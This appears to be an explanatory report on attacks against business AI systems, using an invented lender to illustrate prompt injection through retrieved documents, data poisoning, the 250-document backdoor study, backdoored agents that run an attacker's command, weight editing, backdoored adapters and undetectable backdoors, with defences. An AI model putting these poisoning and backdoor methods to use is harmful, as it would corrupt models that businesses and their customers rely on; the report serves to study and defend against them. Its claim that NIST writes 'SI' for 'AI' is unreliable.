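# Attacks on business AI systems, and cybercrime accelerated by AI

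## Business AI systems and the ways an attacker can reach them

Companies use AI models to score payments for fraud, forecast demand and search contracts, and some let a model send emails or move money. Criminals and state-backed hackers can attack these systems to make them take wrong decisions, stop working or leak confidential data. They can also use AI as a tool in familiar kinds of attack, such as writing a convincing email or finding a flaw in software. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which follows hacking groups, sorts its cases in the same way, into "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target".

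GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, finds that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. This finding is mostly about speed and scale, and less about new kinds of crime. AI systems are also targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers were going after the software around the leading models, such as code libraries and add-ons, and had made no breakthrough against the models' core security. AI can be both target and tool in the same incident, because an intruder who reaches a company's AI systems could use the company's own models to find and steal sensitive files.

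*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, is the standard reference for classifying attacks on AI. It sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves attacks on the underlying computers to older cybersecurity taxonomies. This limit is sensible for a taxonomy, but it excludes attacks that can harm a business just as much, such as stealing the password to its AI system.

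### How a model is made and used

A model is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. To train a fraud model, a developer collects past payments, labels each one honest or fraudulent, and runs a program that compares the model's outputs with the labels. A formula called the loss function turns the errors into a single number, the loss, and the program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. The developer doesn't write rules for what fraud looks like, so the model learns whatever patterns in the data reduce the loss, including any that an attacker has put there.

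Training a language model takes more steps. In pre-training, a developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read and check. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A business can fine-tune the model again on its own material.

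Engineers then put the model into use, a stage they call deployment. The weights normally stay fixed, and the model computes an output for each new input. An attack on training therefore has lasting effects, while an attacker who works through the inputs usually has to repeat the attack each time.

Often one company pre-trains a model, another adapts it, and a third builds a product on it. A business that uses the product inherits weaknesses from suppliers it may never have heard of.

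### Three systems at one lender

Wexcombe Loans is an invented lender with three AI systems, each of a different kind.

Wexcombe's fraud scorer is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. It takes in the amount, the time, the age of the account and similar facts about each payment, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Wexcombe blocks payments that score above 0.8 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.8 to a human analyst. Every month it retrains the scorer on the latest payments and the analysts' verdicts. NIST calls systems like this predictive AI, and Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that they still made up most industrial applications.

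The document assistant answers employees' questions about contracts, policies and customer letters. It runs on an outside supplier's language model, which was not trained on those documents. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages, a step called retrieval, and puts them in the model's input along with the question and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, with no separate channel for instructions, so the assistant can treat a sentence in a customer's letter as an order. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into an ordinary form.

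Wexcombe's third system pays invoices. It is an AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, which at Wexcombe can read the accounts mailbox, look up purchase orders and schedule payments. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats this until the task is finished. Wexcombe lets the agent make payments under $10,000 without approval. An employee may notice a strange answer from the document assistant, but the money may be gone by the time anyone notices a strange payment.

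### Points of entry and aims

An attacker can reach a business AI system through its training data, its weights and files, its live inputs, the documents it retrieves, or the surrounding software and its keys. One such key is an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service, such as an AI model, on the key owner's account.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' aims under the traditional headings of computer security. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, including wrong decisions. An availability breakdown is an outage, or a slowdown bad enough to amount to one. Theft falls under privacy, which in this field covers secrets about the model as well as personal data. The table gives an example for each combination of aim and point of entry.

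| Point of entry | At Wexcombe | Wrong decisions | Outage | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past payments and analysts' verdicts | The scorer learns to pass certain frauds | Accuracy falls until staff switch the scorer off | Planted records help the attacker infer facts about the rest of the data |
| Weights and files | Models from outside suppliers | Hidden behaviour changes the output on a chosen signal | Damaged weights give useless outputs | Hidden behaviour makes the model reveal data it handles |
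| Live inputs | Payment details, typed questions | A disguised fraud gets a low score | Inputs that need heavy computation slow the system | Repeated queries reveal the model or its training data |
| Retrieved documents | Contracts, letters, invoices | A false summary, or a payment to the wrong account | Planted instructions tie the assistant up in long tasks | The assistant sends confidential text to the attacker |
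| Software and keys | Code libraries, API keys, staff accounts | Altered code changes what the model receives or returns | Extortionists lock the servers | Stolen keys open data stores and paid AI services |

Researchers often use "poisoning" for attacks through either the training data or the weights. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by who does the training. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies corrupted data and the victim trains a model on it in the usual way. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure, may also alter the data, and gives the victim a finished model. The distinction matters for Wexcombe because checking its payment records would not protect it against a poisoned model from a supplier.

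The rows also differ in how much access an attacker needs, which is sometimes very little. Anyone can apply for a loan or email an invoice. Wexcombe retrains its scorer on recent payments, including some made by fraudsters, so a patient customer can even influence next month's model without breaking into anything. For language models, a tiny share of the training data can be enough. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used only 250 documents to plant hidden behaviour in models.

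Some attacks, such as backdoors, need two points of entry. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular word. The attacker must first get the behaviour into the model, through its data, weights or training code, and later get the trigger into a live input. If Wexcombe's scorer had a backdoor triggered by a certain payment reference, the attacker would still have to send a payment with that reference.

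For generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images), Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as an attacker's aim, which means getting round the restrictions a developer has placed on a model. Misuse poses little direct risk to Wexcombe. It mainly affects the companies that supply models and everyone whom criminals use those models to target.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks cover the range between these, where the attacker might know the design but not the weights, or have data similar to the training data.

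Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a bank's fraud model, but researchers assume it because a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker should hold against the rest. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because the attacker uses the same interface as any customer. They report that recent methods for fooling a classifier typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Wexcombe has less reason to worry about this than the operator of a free online service does, because a fraudster probing Wexcombe's scorer has to make real payments from real accounts and sees only whether each payment went through, not the score. An analyst would also probably notice a thousand attempts.

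An attacker who does not know a model's details can train a substitute, develop an attack using full knowledge of that substitute, and try the attack on the target. Such attacks often work on the target too, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. The attacker can also use the target's answers to many queries to build a copy of it, which is known as model extraction. Keeping a model's details secret therefore gives some protection, but it is hard to say how much.

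The same uncertainty applies to most defences in this field. Vassilev and colleagues point out that there are no information-theoretic security proofs for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt protections because they seem to work in tests, but a new attack can defeat them.

### From spam filters to a government taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks of this kind back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but the first business system to suffer from them in earnest was the spam filter. A simple filter is a linear classifier. It gives each word *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold:

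*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a spam filter gives "prize" a weight of 2.0 and "claim" a weight of 1.5, and its threshold is 3. A message with both words scores 3.5, and the filter stops it. The spammer then adds "agenda" and "minutes", words common in honest mail, with weights of −0.4 and −0.3. The score drops to 2.8 and the message goes through with its offer unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues' "Adversarial Classification" (2004) and work by Lowd and Meek (2005) showed that linear spam filters were vulnerable to such changes. Altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it is now called an evasion attack.

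Poisoning has a similar origin. Researchers demonstrated it in 2006 against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters. In 2013, two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, independently found a general method for evasion. With access to the model's weights, they could calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most. The method worked on neural networks, the family of models behind modern AI, and research on the subject grew quickly afterward.

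NIST first tried to standardize the vocabulary in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft it replaced in 2023 with the AI 100-2 series. That series includes the March 2025 edition. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft under the same title that focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. Readers searching for the draft may need to use "SI", for super intelligence, which NIST now writes in place of "AI". The draft is open for comment until December 18, 2026, so the 2025 edition remains the settled reference.

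### The stages of a computer intrusion

Ordinary intrusions follow a fairly regular sequence. The intruders study the victim, its staff and its suppliers, and prepare tools and accounts. They gain a first foothold with a deceptive email (phishing), a stolen password, or an exploit (code or a procedure that uses a software flaw). They then run their own programs, make sure they can get back in, acquire wider permissions and hide from security software. Next, they move from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation, which is called lateral movement. The time from first access to this step is the breakout time. Finally, they copy out data, or lock the victim's files and demand payment, as ransomware gangs do. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which is divided into tactics (the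 purpose of a step, such as initial access) and techniques (a way of achieving it, such as phishing). Each technique has a code so that investigators can compare cases. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers techniques that involve AI systems.

Google Threat Intelligence Group used ATT&CK to list the techniques it had seen attackers improve with AI. Nine of the 13 entries belong to reconnaissance and the preparation of tools, which happen before the intruder touches the victim's network. This may be partly because Google can see what people ask its own Gemini models but sees less of what happens elsewhere. The later stages are changing too. GAO's list of emerging trends includes agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input.

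An attack on an AI system can also begin with an ordinary intrusion. An intruder with a Wexcombe analyst's password could log in, move to the server that holds the labelled payments, and mark a few hundred frauds as honest. The scorer would be trained on those false labels at the next monthly retraining, and resetting the password would not undo the effect.

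## Poisoning the data a model learns from

An attacker doesn't need an analyst's password to corrupt Wexcombe's fraud scorer, because ordinary customers' payments go into its training data.

Suppose Wexcombe sends payments to an analyst whenever the scorer's learned fraud rate for that type of merchant is above 2%. Last month customers made 1,000 payments to gift-card sellers, and 40 were fraudulent, a rate of 4%. A gang that wants to spend stolen money on gift cards opens some accounts and makes 3,000 small, harmless payments to the same kind of seller. The next training set has 40 frauds in 4,000 payments. The learned rate drops to 1%, so Wexcombe stops sending gift-card payments to an analyst.

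The gang made 3,000 harmless payments, but 1,001 would have been enough, because the fraction 40/(1,000 + *n*) falls below 2% once *n* passes 1,000. The other 1,999 make the effect last longer. Wexcombe will eventually label the new frauds and retrain, but with 4,000 payments on file it will need 41 more labelled frauds to push the rate back over 2%, instead of the one it would have needed with 2,001 on file.

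All the gang's payments are real and correctly labelled, so a check of the labels would find nothing wrong. A real scorer combines many features, so the gang would have less control over the result than in this example.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Training is an optimisation: the developer looks for the weights that make the loss as small as possible. A poisoner solves a second optimisation wrapped around the developer's. Call the clean data *D*, the attacker's records *P* and the weights *θ*. The developer, who can't tell the two sets of records apart, computes

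*θ*\*(*P*) = the *θ* that minimises Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*, *y*), summed over every example (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P* together,

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The attacker, who can add at most *k* records, looks for

the *P* that maximises *A*(*θ*\*(*P*)), with |*P*| ≤ *k*,

where *A* measures whatever the attacker wants. For the gift-card gang, *A* is 1 if the learned rate ends up below 2% and 0 otherwise.

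This problem is hard because scoring one candidate *P* exactly requires training a model on it. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found a method for one older kind of classifier, which draws a boundary between two classes. They could calculate how the boundary would shift as a single training point moved, so they started with an ordinary point and moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors on other data.

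Neural networks have no such convenient solution. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, count about 10²¹ ways to choose nine poisoned examples from a pool of 900. They trained a small model to predict how well a given set would work, used it to rank millions of sets, and ran real fine-tuning only on a shortlist. In three tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they kept the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The attack succeeded from 3% to 80% of the time, depending only on which examples they chose. A company that tests its defences with randomly chosen poison could therefore badly underestimate its risk. However, the attacker needs a few hundred rounds of fine-tuning to run the search.

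### What poisoning can aim at

If *A* is the model's error on all inputs, the attack degrades the whole model, which was Biggio's aim. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that a poisoned insurance model caught 47% of fraudulent claims, down from 88%, and that its overall accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published scores imply that about 8% of claims were fraudulent in the test before poisoning and 20% in the test after. Most insurers would notice a 23-point fall in accuracy and go back to an earlier version of the model.

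An attack on specific cases is harder to notice. The gift-card gang wants the scorer to be wrong about only one type of merchant, so the scorer's overall accuracy barely changes.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies examples but has no control over their labels, and the labels are correct. Shafahi and colleagues showed how this could work on image classifiers in *Poison Frogs!* (2018). Say the attacker wants the classifier to mistake one particular photo of an aeroplane, *t*, for a frog. The attacker takes a real photo of a frog, *b*, and looks for an altered version *p* that minimises

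‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*p* − *b*‖²,

where *f* is the network's internal representation of an image and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the altered photo towards the aeroplane as the network represents it. The second keeps it looking like a frog to a person, so an honest labeller marks it "frog". Once the developer trains on it, the network tends to class that region of its internal space as frog, including the aeroplane. In some of these tests one altered photo was enough, when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The gang's payments are clean-label poison of a much cruder sort.

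For a backdoor, *A* rewards the hidden behaviour on inputs with the trigger and ordinary behaviour on the rest. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) applies this idea to models that read sequences of card transactions. A bank might test such a model on transactions it has kept back, to check that nobody has replaced the model. The attacker aims to keep the model's answers on those transactions unchanged while making a particular pattern of payments trigger the hidden behaviour.

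### How poison gets in

Developers of large models collect much of their data with crawlers, programs that copy public web pages. Carlini and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), pointed out that some big image datasets are only lists of links. When a website on the list lets its domain expire, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. The next developer to download the dataset gets the new pictures. Carlini's team calculated that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, a figure cited by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026).

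Attackers can also plant text in comment sections, without paying for a domain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found comment systems on 3.4% of crawled pages. When the researchers simulated planting comments on these pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into a training set.

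At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000. But that rate includes the 3.4% chance that a random page has comments. If the attacker targeted only pages with comments, and the crawler visited them, about 4% of attempts would succeed and the attacker would have to try about 6,300 pages. Both page counts are rough, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and used one developer's published filters. Many sites also have spam protection that doesn't show in a saved copy of the page.

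Attackers can also poison training data through user feedback. A company might train a model on customers' ratings of a chatbot's answers, or on the emails they mark as "not spam". If Wexcombe texts customers to ask "Was this you?" and records a "yes" as an honest payment, a fraudster who controls the account can reply "yes" and have a fraudulent payment recorded as honest.

Retraining on live data lets attackers poison a model as the gift-card gang did. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) notes that companies usually guard their original training data much better. Models that update continuously may be more exposed than Wexcombe's, which retrains once a month. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) fed an image classifier a series of poisoned batches that did no visible harm but made it more fragile.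 Its accuracy then dropped sharply after one update on a final batch. The attacker in these tests could adapt each batch to the model's current state, which few outsiders could do with a bank's model.

### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that a poisoner had to control some percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models would be hard to poison, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic and two British institutes.

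The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

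Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short made-up tag (the trigger) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. If the backdoor worked, the finished model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. As a control, they gave the models the same 300 test passages without the trigger.

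With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while the text without the trigger stayed normal. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the 600-million-parameter model, about 22 times as large a share, but the backdoor was no stronger.

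Unlike the gift-card attack, this one doesn't depend on the proportion of poisoned examples in the data. That is probably because honest gift-card payments are evidence about the rate the gang wants to change, so more of them would dilute the poison, while almost nothing in 260 billion tokens of ordinary text is evidence about what follows a made-up tag. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples.

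A second set of tests used a different behaviour, switching from English to German. To save money, the team took a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen mattered far more than their share of the data. The attack took more examples when they were packed closely together, perhaps because the model then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data. The model mostly ignored triggers that looked similar to the real one.

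The pattern held in fine-tuning too. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions but give harmful answers to those that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. There, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a formula they fitted to the results, the number needed grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset. Log log *n* rises from 1.9 to 2.4 over this range. The order of the data mattered more than its size. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards nearly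 erased the backdoor.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy but not very profitable. Anthropic's account of the work left open whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, rather than reaching a particular number, and that an attacker who can place one web page can make it longer. By the same logic, 250 planted comments are not equivalent to 250 poisoned documents. The comments in Graf's simulation averaged 37.5 words.

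Companies also train their models further before releasing them, and this may remove a backdoor. In a small test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But the training targeted almost exactly the behavior the model had to unlearn, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't do that.

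Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a folder name containing "anthropic", which could already exist on a victim's computer without the attacker putting it there.

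When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. An average success rate of only 8% per try could produce that figure, but an attacker may need just one success. The agents almost never ran the command on ordinary requests. The 92.7% figure came from poisoned documents that stated the rule for running the command in plain prose, as a technical manual might. With sample conversations that acted out the rule instead, the figure was 3.2%.

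With documents as long as those Hu and colleagues used, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents. They also tried 2,500 poisoned documents with a different trigger, made of rare characters. The agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 tries succeeded. The same trigger averaged 10.5% with 500,000 documents. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower success rate, so the exact figure means little. Still, teaching a model a dangerous behaviour seems to take far more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish, at least if the behaviour has to survive later training.

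It is unclear whether size makes a model more or less vulnerable. Hu's attack got stronger as the models grew, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse after instruction tuning. They planted text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers favouring the chosen company by 19 points before instruction tuning but only 2.6 points after it. In their smallest model, 7.4 points remained after tuning. The two teams planted very different things, Hu's a fixed command and Graf's a mild preference, and neither tested a model close to the size of the leading ones.

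*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which diluting poisoned data with clean data could strengthen the poison's effect. Some of the experiments used 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. The result depended on the type of clean data. The model learned the planted habit of answering in German when the clean examples included sequences of numbers, but never when they were all general instructions.

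### Provenance checks and filters

The most direct defence is to control where data comes from. The publisher of a list of image links can store a fingerprint of each file, as Carlini and colleagues recommended, so that developers can discard any image that has changed. This stops the expired-domain attack, but it doesn't catch files that were already poisoned when the fingerprints were made. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the page they appear on and giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in.

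Wexcombe knows exactly where its data comes from, but this gives it limited protection because the gang are customers. It could limit how much each customer counts. If the 3,000 payments came from ten accounts and Wexcombe kept at most 20 per account, only 200 would enter the training set. Assuming the limit left the original 1,000 payments alone, the learned rate would be 40/1,200, or 3.3%, and the analysts would keep looking. The gang would need 51 accounts to get under 2%. The limit is inexpensive, and it would force the gang to open more accounts, which lenders already know how to police.

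Automatic quality filters can miss most poisoned data. Developers of language models run these filters on crawled text and code, and Zhang and colleagues tested them on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Checking by hand, they found false facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A standard code filter passed 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code from public projects. Of the Poison Fountain code that passed, 65.2% was faulty, so the filter barely reduced the share of faulty code.

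The text filters removed more, but for the wrong reasons. Depending on the filter, they passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose, and they mostly rejected it because it looked like technical documentation. They also rejected real documentation. In another test, one filter passed 91.9% of a set of machine-generated nonsense pages when the paragraphs ended in full stops and 16.4% when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues also ran examples from three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and these passed at nearly the same rate as clean versions of the same texts.

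Other defences look for signs of poison during training. A model tends to learn backdoored examples sooner than clean ones, because a trigger is such a reliable clue. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, exploit this by training a model on the poison and using it to pick out the poisoned examples. They report that this removes backdoors almost perfectly, with little loss of accuracy. But the method needs poison that is easier to learn than the rest of the data, and a harmless gift-card payment is no easier to learn than any other payment. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and well-hidden backdoors.

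### A guarantee from voting

One defence comes with a proof. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (2021) makes no attempt to recognise poison. The developer divides the training records into groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at the content of each record, and trains a separate model on each group. The models then vote on every new input. A record that an attacker adds or removes affects one group, so it can change one vote at most. Changing a vote from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the leader has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, then *r* added or removed records can't change the result as long as

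2*r* < *a* − *b*.

Suppose Wexcombe trains 250 models, and 160 vote that a payment is fraudulent while 90 vote that it is honest, a gap of 70. With 34 poisoned records, the worst possible result is 126 to 124, and Wexcombe still blocks the payment. With 35, the vote could be tied, so the guarantee no longer holds. Altering an existing record can count as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may join another. The guarantee holds however the poisoned records are designed, but it only ensures that they won't change the answer, so an answer that was already wrong will stay wrong.

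To guarantee that voting would withstand the gift-card gang's 1,001 added payments, Wexcombe would need a gap of at least 2,003 votes, and so at least 2,003 models in complete agreement. If it had a million payments to train on, 1% of them fraudulent, each model would learn from about 500 payments, about five of them fraudulent. Such models would probably be too inaccurate to agree. Voting might still defeat the gang in practice, but nobody could prove that it would.

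The method suits a developer who has plenty of data and a simple classifier, and who faces an attacker able to insert a few dozen records. It is impractical for pre-training a large language model, because guaranteeing protection against 250 poisoned documents would require training more than 500 separate models.

### Campaigns and known victims

Some people are openly trying to poison AI models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Poison Fountain launched in January 2026 with the stated aim of damaging "machine intelligence systems". Its organisers ask website owners to pass its faulty text and code to visiting crawlers. An unnamed source told the news site The Register that the members work for major American AI companies. Other activists run "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to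 waste their time.

Some of this material has reached public datasets. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed and 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, all captured between January and June 2026. They also scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page, from 2025. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they take. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the material, so its effect is unknown. The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply here, because Poison Fountain plants no trigger. It is meant to make models worse in general, and for that it would have to compete with all the correct text and code in the dataset.

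AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is the activists' best-known success, but it may not have been poisoning. Search summaries rely on retrieval, so the false claim could have reached this one without entering any training data.

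Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts over the previous winter to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist abuse. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Tay is an imperfect example of poisoned training because it was partly just repeating what people told it to say.

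Neither case involves a measured financial loss, and a loss caused by poisoning would be hard to recognise. If the gift-card gang succeeded, Wexcombe would eventually find a run of frauds that its scorer had let through, but it would find the same thing if fraudsters had just started using gift cards more often.

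## Tampering with the model's weights, files and hardware

An attacker who trains Wexcombe's fraud scorer, stores its file or runs its server can change the model directly, without having to poison any payment records.

### Outsourced training

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who can't afford to train a neural network and hires someone else to do it. The customer chooses the network's structure and sends the training data, and the trainer sends back the weights. The customer tests the network on labelled examples withheld from the trainer and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer can do anything during training, as long as the network passes that test.

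The researchers tried this with photos of American traffic signs. They added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to copies of the training photos and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network was 89.3% accurate on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for one trained on unaltered photos, so a customer would have had no reason to reject it. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

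Many buyers adapt a model before using it, so the team took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean photos of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived, but weakly. Accuracy on photos with the trigger was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network adapted from a clean original. The team then found the neurons in the American network that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After the same Swedish retraining, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 45.1% with the trigger and from 74.9% to 68.3% without it.

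### Edited weights and add-on adapters

Multiplying a few weights by 20 is a crude edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues published a more precise one for language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a method known as ROME. In some layers of a language model, a matrix *W* turns a vector *k*, which represents a subject such as a person's name, into a vector *Wk*, which carries information about that subject. To replace the information about one subject *k*\* with a new vector *v*\*, the editor computes

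*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ, with *u* chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k*\* = 1.

Then *W*′*k*\* = *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) = *v*\*, as intended. The output for any other subject *k* shifts in proportion to *u*ᵀ*k*, so the editor picks a *u* that makes this number small for most other subjects.

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used ROME to edit an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, under a name one letter short of the real developer's. The edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on the benchmark Mithril ran. Li and colleagues' *BadEdit* (2024) used similar edits, with only 15 examples, to insert backdoors that are activated by a trigger.

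An attacker can also leave the main model alone and publish a backdoored adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises a model for some task. The most common type, LoRA, replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are long, thin matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank 8 adapter for it has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. People share adapters freely because they are so small. *LoRA-as-an-Attack* (2024) showed that an attacker could train one backdoored adapter and merge it into other people's useful ones without further training. Wexcombe could therefore take its document assistant's model from a reputable company and still get a backdoor from an adapter for summarising contracts.

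### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a careful buyer could always find a backdoor by testing. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key and later sells applicants a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to get any loan approved.

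In this definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first is a dishonest training procedure that produces a classifier and a key. The second uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest classifier from an honest one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Black-box" and "white-box" here describe the access of the buyer who tests the classifier, not the attacker's.

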